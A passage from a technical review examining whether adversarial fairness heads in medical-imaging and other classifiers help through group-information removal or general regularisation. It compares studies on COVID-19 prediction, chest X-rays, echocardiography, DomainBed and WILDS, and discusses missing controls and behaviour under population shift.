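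*Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training* (Rohanian, Kouchaki and colleagues, 2022) compared fairness heads with a more general constraint. Its networks predicted a COVID-19 test result from blood tests and vital signs taken when a patient arrived at hospital. One network had fairness heads for age, sex and ethnicity. Another had none, but training slightly altered its internal numbers in the direction that most increased the task loss, so that it learned to tolerate small disturbances. All the networks learned from Oxford patients, and the table gives their AUROC in Oxford and at three other English hospital groups.

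| Test patients | Ordinary training | Fairness heads | General perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.857 |
| Birmingham | 0.864 | 0.859 | 0.853 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.861 | 0.851 | 0.812 |
| Portsmouth | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.817 |

Neither the fairness heads nor the perturbation raised AUROC at any hospital. In Oxford, both lowered it by almost the same small amount, which would fit the idea that a fairness head is just another constraint. At the other hospitals, the perturbation usually lowered it much more than the heads did. However, Rohanian and colleagues did not match the strengths of the two methods, so the heads may have been a weaker constraint.

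They also trained networks on one group and tested them on the other, for example training on women and testing on men. In all six tests, the AUROC with fairness heads was within 0.002 of that with ordinary training. They conclude that the heads do not harm generalisation between groups, but this design can't test the most relevant head, the one for the attribute that separates the groups. If every training patient is a woman, the sex head's labels are all the same, so its reversed gradient cannot train the encoder to remove information about sex. The researchers did not run these tests with the general perturbation.

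The evidence that group information was removed is also weak. The researchers trained a probe on the ordinary network's representation and applied it, without retraining, to the other two networks. For age, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.57 with the fairness heads and 0.47 with the perturbation. But separately trained networks often arrange the same information differently, so the probe might also have failed on a second ordinary network.

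Distorting the training images is another constraint that needs no group labels. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, rotated, sheared and shrank chest X-rays at random and added a fisheye effect. They tested how well new networks could predict each attribute from the original and the distorted images. They also compared error rates between groups for ten X-ray findings.

| Attribute | AUROC for predicting it, original images | AUROC for predicting it, distorted images | Gap in error rate, original → distorted training |
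|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.71 to 0.83 | 5.5 → 5.2 points |
| Age | 0.80 to 0.97 | 0.58 to 0.84 | 20.8 → 17.9 points |
| Sex | 0.992 | 0.986 | 2.7 → 2.1 points |

The sex gap shrank by 22%, although sex remained almost perfectly recognisable, while the race gap shrank by only 5%. If hiding the attribute were what narrows the gap, the sex gap should have shrunk least. All of these changes are uncertain; the 95% interval for the original sex gap, for example, runs from −0.9 to 6.3 points. The distortions also lowered the AUROC for the findings from 0.744 on original images to 0.724.

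Wang and colleagues compared this approach with an adversarial method and five other ways of reducing bias, and none was consistently best across groups and measures. The fairness head therefore had no clear advantage over a method that ignores the group.

They also tried distortion on detecting Alzheimer's disease in 1,195 brain scans from 272 people. The error-rate gap fell from 27.3 to 12.8 points for age and from 25.8 to 17.8 for sex. If the overfitting argument is right, effects should be larger on a small dataset, as they were here, but a test set of 243 scans is too small to confirm it.

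### Mild and incomplete removal

Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier gains came from incomplete removal of group information. This assumes that removing some of it can regularise a model, but that removing all of it also destroys useful evidence.

The results of a heart ultrasound experiment fit the pattern this would predict. In *Multi-View Echocardiographic Embedding for Accessible AI Development*, Tohyama, Han and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder, with adversarial heads for sex and race, to combine the videos from one examination into a single representation. They trained simple classifiers on this representation for 21 tasks, such as detecting a weak heartbeat or a leaking valve.

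Without the heads, the new encoder raised average AUROC by 8.4 points over an existing method (95% interval 7.5 to 9.4). With the heads at a removal strength of 0.1, the gain was 9.0 points (8.1 to 10.0). Stronger removal lowered performance substantially.

Almost all of the gain therefore came from the new encoder, and because the intervals overlap, it is unclear whether the heads added anything. At a strength of 0.1, sex and race were also no harder to predict than without the heads. Tohyama and colleagues suggest that the encoder may have learned features that depend less on demographic shortcuts, but they found no reduction in the differences between racial groups. If the extra 0.6 points are real, general regularisation explains them at least as well as less dependence on demographic shortcuts does.

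The effect on fairness is larger. The next table compares Parikh and colleagues' results for detecting fluid in the lungs on X-rays. In the table, "flow" refers to their fair normalising flow, trained for marginal alignment. The fairness head's results come from a separate set of runs, so comparisons with it are approximate.

| Training | Probe's AUROC for sex | Equalised-odds gap | AUROC for the disease |
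|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.978 | 0.102 | 0.839 |
| Fairness head | 0.950 | 0.033 | 0.842 |
| Flow, strength 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.088 | 0.835 |
| Flow, strength 0.50 | 0.631 | 0.019 | 0.835 |
| Flow, strength 0.95 | 0.623 | 0.048 | 0.830 |

The weakest flow removed much more of the readable information about sex than the fairness head did, but it left a gap more than twice as large. "Incomplete removal" is therefore too vague to explain the improvement. A mild method may narrow the gap if it happens to remove the information that the task head uses, and a probe does not measure which information that is. This fits Brown and colleagues' finding that networks with equal amounts of age information could differ greatly in fairness.

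Some of the removal of group information may come from compression rather than the fairness objective. In an exploratory run with one seed, Parikh and colleagues compressed the representation while training only on the disease. Depending on the setting, the probe's AUROC for sex fell from 0.961 to between 0.554 and 0.803, while disease AUROC fell only from 0.840 to about 0.833. A small representation apparently has less room for information that the task doesn't need. Parikh and colleagues do not report fairness gaps for these compressed models, so the run does not show whether compression alone can produce the benefit.

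The regularisation explanation therefore remains plausible but untested. There was also little improvement in accuracy to explain in these X-ray experiments. With the fairness head, disease AUROC was 0.003 higher than with ordinary training for fluid in the lungs and 0.006 lower for an enlarged heart. Both differences were about as large as the variation between seeds.

### Which controls are missing

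| Study | Cooperative head | Reversed head for a random or irrelevant attribute | Ordinary regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Yes | Partly, by balancing age | No |
| Adi and colleagues | Yes, for speakers | No | No |
| Rohanian and colleagues | No | No | Yes, strength not matched |
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | Yes, image distortion |
| Tohyama and colleagues | No | No | No |
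| Parikh and colleagues | No | No | Partly, by compression |

Paul, Hadzic and colleagues also tested random noise, an ordinary regulariser, in the mental health survey experiment described earlier, and it produced part of the fairness head's gain in accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared fairness heads with weight averaging, which uses no group labels, on data from new hospitals.

None of the studies in the table compared a real fairness head with a reversed head trained on random labels, or with an ordinary regulariser matched to the head's strength. Both controls would be easy to add to Brown and colleagues' design, since a random-label head needs only a new column of labels. The most informative version would use their biased training data and test the networks on balanced data, where relying on age no longer improves accuracy. If a random-label head or dropout then improved accuracy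 and fairness as much as the age head, there would be no reason to credit the fairness task in particular. If only the age head helped, the benefit would have to come from removing information about age.

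## What happens when the model meets a different population

According to the futility theorem, removing group information can raise an ideal model's accuracy only if the training data contain a bias that is absent where the model is used. This may be the case when a hospital buys a model trained elsewhere, but whether a fairness head then helps depends partly on the kind of bias.

### Three ways a dataset can be biased

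For each of the three kinds of bias that Jones and colleagues distinguish in their theorem, Jones and Glocker give a medical example.

In a presentation disparity, the disease looks different in different groups. Suppose clinics in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than clinics in another, so their scans show more advanced disease. A model whose representation includes the region can use signs of advanced disease in one and early signs in the other. Removing the region information should help if the model is used at a new hospital that scans everyone at the same stage. Removing group information could do harm if the difference is lasting, for example because a disease affects men's and women's bodies differently. The model then needs that information to interpret the image.

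A prevalence disparity means that a disease is more common in one group's records than in another's. For example, unequal access to healthcare can make a disease more common among a hospital's patients of one race. Ordinary training then raises the predicted risk for everyone of that race. Removing race information should improve accuracy at a hospital where this link is absent, but reduce it where the link persists.

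In an annotation disparity, the same disease is labelled differently in different groups. For example, a program that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports may miss more of them in one language than in another. A model that recognises patients from the group with more missed diagnoses can learn to underdiagnose them. Removing the group information should help, because the better labels from the other patients then influence the predictions for everyone. The gain would show up only in a test with correct labels.

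Training data cannot show which differences between groups will persist in a new population, because different causal processes can produce the same records. Jones and Glocker call this the "no fair lunch" problem. Every method for reducing bias relies on an assumption about which differences a model should keep, and someone who knows the medical field has to make that assumption.

### What a fairness head removes in each case

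To test the three biases, Jones and colleagues took half of the positive cases in one group and either removed them from the data, relabelled them as negative or blurred their images.

An example shows how differently a fairness head would respond. Suppose there are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 400 ill in each group. One sign is visible in the image of every ill patient and no healthy one. The researchers alter the data for 200 of the ill women. Any fairness head pushes the encoder to drop direct evidence of sex, such as body shape. The table shows what else the head pushes the encoder to drop, assuming the sign is still visible in a blurred image.

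| Change to 200 ill women | Men with the sign | Women with the sign | Standard head also pushes out | Conditional head also pushes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (prevalence) | 40% | 25% | The sign | Nothing |
| Labelled healthy (annotation) | 40% | 40% | Nothing | The sign |
| Image blurred (presentation) | 40% | 40% | The blur | The blur |

The conditional head causes problems when women are mislabelled, because it compares people with the same recorded label. Among people recorded as healthy, a quarter of the women and none of the men have the sign, so the sign indicates sex within that class.

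The blur is the easiest case for both heads. It appears only in ill women, so an ordinary network can learn that blur means disease, a shortcut that stops working when the test images are sharp. Because the blur also identifies women, a head that hides sex removes it from the representation and keeps the real sign of disease. A natural presentation disparity, such as late referral, may not identify both the group and the disease as clearly.

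### Jones and colleagues' shifted tests

Jones and colleagues trained networks on each altered dataset and tested them on data without the planted bias. They planted the biases themselves because suitable real data are hard to find. Researchers rarely know all the biases in a dataset, and anyone who had an unbiased dataset could train on that instead.

The fairness head beat ordinary training only when the bias was the presentation disparity and the group was easy to recognise from the image. Accuracy then rose for the group with the altered images and stayed about the same for the other. With the other two biases, the head helped little at best. Where the group was hard to recognise, accuracy fell substantially in both groups. The class-conditional head followed the same trends, although in the simple example it has a clear advantage when the bias is in prevalence.

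Subgroup separability was therefore as important as the type of bias. It ranged from an AUROC of 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in the Boston chest X-rays. Across the eleven pairs of dataset and attribute, the head's effect on accuracy improved as separability rose, a statistically significant association.

### Why separability matters

A model that predicts the outcome from an image implicitly averages over the groups the patient might belong to:

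P(Y | X) = Σₐ P(Y | X, A = a) · P(A = a | X)

The last factor is separability, or how much the image reveals about a patient's group. Suppose a labelling program misses 60% of ill women and no ill men, so among patients with a clear sign of disease, it records all the men but only 40% of the women as ill. If the image shows that such a patient is a woman, a model trained on these labels gives her a 40% chance of disease and predicts that she is healthy. If the image reveals nothing about sex and the groups are equally large, the model gives every such patient a 70% chance and predicts disease, so the women get the right diagnosis without any fairness method.

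Jones and Glocker tested this using ordinary training. They relabelled a quarter of one group's positive cases as negative and compared ten networks trained on these labels with ten trained on the original ones. No combination of dataset and group with separability below 0.9 showed a significant loss of accuracy. Above that level, the loss for the mislabelled group grew with separability. In the Boston X-rays with sex as the group, accuracy also fell for men, whose labels were correct. Jones and Glocker believe the network had learned separate rules for men and women, which left fewer examples for each.

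At low separability, an ordinary network has little opportunity to use the group as a shortcut, so a fairness head has little to correct and can still lower accuracy, as it did on familiar data. There is more to correct at high separability. The small size of the low-separability datasets may again explain part of the pattern.

A model can also encode the group more strongly at one hospital than at another. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) applied 13 detection methods to pretrained models' representations of chest X-rays. Among patients with no finding, one method detected sex in the Stanford data and five did in the Boston data. These counts are rough, since three of the methods also raised false alarms on synthetic data with no group signal.

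### Fairness gaps at new hospitals

Yang and colleagues ran a much larger test with real differences between hospitals. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, covering every combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes, six training methods, twelve settings and three random seeds. The tasks were to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or the absence of any finding. The attributes were age, race, sex, and sex and race combined. The methods were ordinary training, two that put more emphasis on underserved groups, one that averages a network's weights over time, a standard fairness head and a class-conditional one.

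On other Boston patients, the fairness head could close gaps between groups while keeping AUROC similar. One such gap appeared in networks with ordinary training, which missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. But fairer models tended to have lower average precision and F1 scores for the two tasks the paper describes.

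The researchers then applied the networks to five datasets from Stanford, Bethesda (two), Alicante in Spain and Hanoi in Vietnam. AUROC carried over consistently, but fairness did not. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between the gap across age groups in Boston and the same gap elsewhere was 0.98. For a collapsed lung and groups defined by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three more had a positive one below 0.5.

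One network tested in the opposite direction, trained at Stanford and then applied in Boston, became less fair. At Stanford, it wrongly classified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, which opened a gap of 3.2 points.

To compare the training methods, Yang and colleagues kept only networks whose AUROC in Boston was within 5% of the best ordinary network's. For each method, they chose the remaining network with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. They then measured its gap in 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, and compared it with the smallest gap they could have achieved by using the outside data to choose a network. The standard fairness head came closest to this smallest gap on average. In a separate comparison across all methods, choosing the network whose representation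 contained the least information about the group led to smaller gaps in the outside datasets than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston.

This is the best evidence that fairness heads help in new populations, but it concerns fairness gaps among networks already screened for adequate AUROC. It does not show that a fairness head makes predictions more accurate at a new hospital, and the heads in Rohanian and colleagues' COVID-19 study did not. A smaller gap can also result from levelling down. The reported p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁷ does not imply a huge effect, because it comes from comparing sets of 1,000 resampled averages and would shrink further with more resampling. Yang and colleagues also set decision thresholds separately for each dataset, which a hospital without labelled images of its own could not do.

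### Planted correlations in everyday images

*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) found larger losses. The training set contained 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. Five kinds were 95% colour and the other five were 95% greyscale. The test set contained every image in both versions, so colour no longer helped to identify the object. On the colour test images, an ordinary network reached 89.0% accuracy, while a network trained only on greyscale images reached 93.0%. Using colour as a shortcut was clearly harmful, so removing that shortcut should have helped.

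The next table gives average accuracy over both versions. In a second test, the two sources were the original photographs and similar ones from another collection. The last column gives mean average precision for 34 attributes of celebrity faces, such as smiling, with men and women weighted equally. Mean average precision measures how well the network ranks faces with an attribute above those without it.

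| Training | Colour or greyscale | Two photo collections | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% | 79.4% | 74.7 |
| Adversary with a 50% target | 83.8% | 74.1% | 71.9 |
| Gradient reversal with projection | 84.1% | 73.1% | not reported |
| Oversampling rare combinations | 89.1% | 78.6% | 77.6 |
| Separate task head for each group | 92.0% | 83.5% | 76.3 |

Both adversarial methods lowered accuracy by about four to six points, even though the test favoured a model without the shortcut. On the face images, adversarial training also made the network exaggerate the link between sex and the other attributes more than ordinary training did. The method with separate task heads did better by using the group label. It trained one head for colour images and another for greyscale images on a shared encoder, then added their scores.

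A probe could distinguish colour from greyscale images with 99.0% accuracy before adversarial training and 78.2% after it, so the adversary did remove information. But in the training data, the object in an image predicts whether the image is in colour 95% of the time. To hide colour from a standard head, the encoder must therefore also confuse some objects with others, and Wang and colleagues saw the object classes overlap in plots of the representation. They also suggest that suppressing the distinction between colour and greyscale may damage generally useful features, because the distinction arises without any bias in the data. When they trained a network only on colour images, a linear classifier could still recognise greyscale images from its representations 82% of the time.

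### Comparisons across domains

Older benchmarks measured the accuracy of models with adversarial heads in new settings. Those heads predicted where an image came from instead of a person's group, so the results are indirect evidence about fairness heads.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets. Each has several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained 45,900 networks, each time holding one domain back for testing, and compared three ways of choosing the final model.

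| Data used to choose the model | Ordinary training | DANN | Class-conditional DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.4% | 66.1% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8% | 61.2% | 61.1% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 68.2% | 68.7% |

None of the eight alternatives beat ordinary training by more than one point on average when both used the same model-selection rule. DANN still trailed ordinary training when researchers chose its settings using labelled images from the test domain, so poor model selection does not fully explain its results.

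*WILDS* (2020) tested models on differences that occur in practice, such as new hospitals and countries. The three robustness methods it tested generally failed to beat ordinary training. The main exception was in detecting toxic comments, where giving more weight to the worst-served group raised that group's accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) added DANN and gave it unlabelled data that ordinary training did not use. *Make the U in UDA Matter* (2023) lists the results side by side, with standard deviations across runs.

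| Task in a new setting | Measure | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images, new hospital | Accuracy | 82.0% ± 7.4 | 68.4% ± 9.2 |
| Animals in camera-trap images, new locations | F1 | 32.2 ± 1.2 | 31.9 ± 1.4 |
| Land use in satellite images, later years | Accuracy in worst region | 34.8% ± 1.5 | 34.6% ± 1.7 |
| Wealth from satellite images, new countries | Correlation | 0.48 ± 0.05 | 0.33 ± 0.10 |

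DANN was no better on any of these tasks and much worse on two, although the tumour results varied widely between runs. Distorting the training images helped more on the tumour task. It raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 70.8% to 82.0%, partly because changes in colour imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared a dozen methods, including Madras and colleagues' fairness head, on seven image datasets. Many of the bias-reduction methods did not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training, but a combination of image distortions consistently narrowed the gaps between groups without reducing accuracy. The optimiser and learning rate affected both accuracy and fairness, so if a study tunes its own method more carefully than the ordinary baseline, the gain it reports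 may come from the tuning.

Most of these tests used data from the same source as the training data. The exception is a set of bird photographs in which the background predicts the species in training but not in the test. Tan and colleagues warn that such datasets may be too simple to represent real fairness problems. *Face4FairShifts* (2025) tests fairness methods on face photographs from new visual domains. It found its dataset harder than two existing ones, but the six methods it compared did not include ordinary training, so the results do not show what a fairness head would add.

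### New prediction tasks

A representation can also be used for a new task rather than a new population. Madras and colleagues' early results on new health insurance tasks were encouraging. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) tested transfer to new tasks more systematically in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, using some tasks closely related to the original and others unrelated to it.

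They trained encoders on 183,896 Californian census records to predict income, with sex as the group, and on about 218,000 health records to predict whether a patient had other serious conditions, with age as the group. They then froze the encoders and trained plain classifiers for four new tasks on each dataset. They measured how closely two tasks were related by how often the tasks' yes-or-no labels agreed. In the census data, agreement with the original task ranged from 86% for a task about earnings to 55% for one about weeks worked. In the health data, it ranged from 70% to 50%, the level expected by chance.

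All five methods did reasonably well on closely related tasks and much worse on weakly related ones. On some health tasks, the representations meant to be fair led to larger differences in positive predictions between groups than ordinary classifiers trained on the original data. None of the five is a standard fairness head, although one builds on adversarial training.

The larger differences also show that the representations still contain information about age. Madras and colleagues argue that the best possible fairness head scores at least as high as the difference that any task head can produce. Ordinary classifiers had differences of 17 to 39 points on the new health tasks, so a representation that leads to an even larger difference must allow a group classifier to score at least 0.17.

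Accuracy also falls because an encoder trained for one task isn't trained to keep information that only other tasks need. Pouget and colleagues changed one method so that its encoder had to preserve enough information to reconstruct the input. This improved results on weakly related tasks but worsened them on closely related ones. When they instead trained the method directly on the difficult tasks, it achieved a reasonable balance of accuracy and fairness, so the tasks were not impossible.

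### How the results fit together

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different outcomes and different kinds of head.

| Study | Information the head hides | Shifted test | Outcome | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Age, sex, race or skin type | Planted bias removed | Accuracy in each group | Higher for one group with altered appearance and high separability, otherwise similar or lower |
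| Yang and colleagues | Age, sex or race | Five outside X-ray datasets | Fairness gap | Smaller on average |
| Wang and colleagues | Colour, image source or sex | Planted or natural correlation balanced out | Accuracy or average precision | Lower |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Visual domain | Unseen visual domain | Accuracy | Slightly lower |
| *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* | Source of the data | New hospitals, places or years | Accuracy and similar measures | Similar or much lower |

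Jones and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues. Age, race and sex are highly separable in chest X-rays, so, based on the planted-bias experiments, a fairness head would be most likely to help there. The gap between groups could also shrink at a new hospital without any gain in accuracy.

The results for prevalence bias are harder to reconcile. Jones and colleagues found little benefit from a fairness head, but one raised accuracy on Han and colleagues' tweets and on Paul, Hadzic and colleagues' retinal photographs. In all three studies, the group was linked to the outcome only in training. The strength of that link may partly explain the difference. Jones and colleagues dropped half of one group's positive cases, which only halves that group's odds of a positive outcome. In the tweets, the odds differed between dialects by a factor of about 16, and in the retinal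 photographs the training data contained no dark-skinned patients with the disease. Group information helps an ordinary network predict the training outcomes much more in the last two cases, so removing it can bring a larger gain.

A strong link between group and class is not enough for an adversary to help, though. In Wang and colleagues' photographs, the odds of belonging to a mostly-colour class were 361 times as high for colour images as for greyscale ones, and the adversary still lowered accuracy. Kim and colleagues' adversary succeeded with coloured digits, where colour was also closely tied to class. Jones and colleagues suggest that the difference is due to the photographs' greater complexity. A digit's shape is easy to separate from its colour, but the features that identify a dog or a lorry may be harder to separate. Tuning is a less convincing explanation, because Wang and colleagues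 chose their adversarial model for the celebrity faces using validation data weighted to balance men and women, and it still did worse.

The results for mislabelled data also conflict with the theory. When a group is easy to recognise, a model trained in the ordinary way learns the labelling errors for that group, and hiding the group should prevent this. Jones and colleagues saw little benefit from hiding it. They had chosen removal strengths at which the adversarial head did no better than always guessing the larger group, but a probe can recover the group even when the head cannot. If the X-ray networks still encoded sex or race, as Parikh and colleagues' adversarially trained networks did, the task head could still have learned a separate rule for the mislabelled group.
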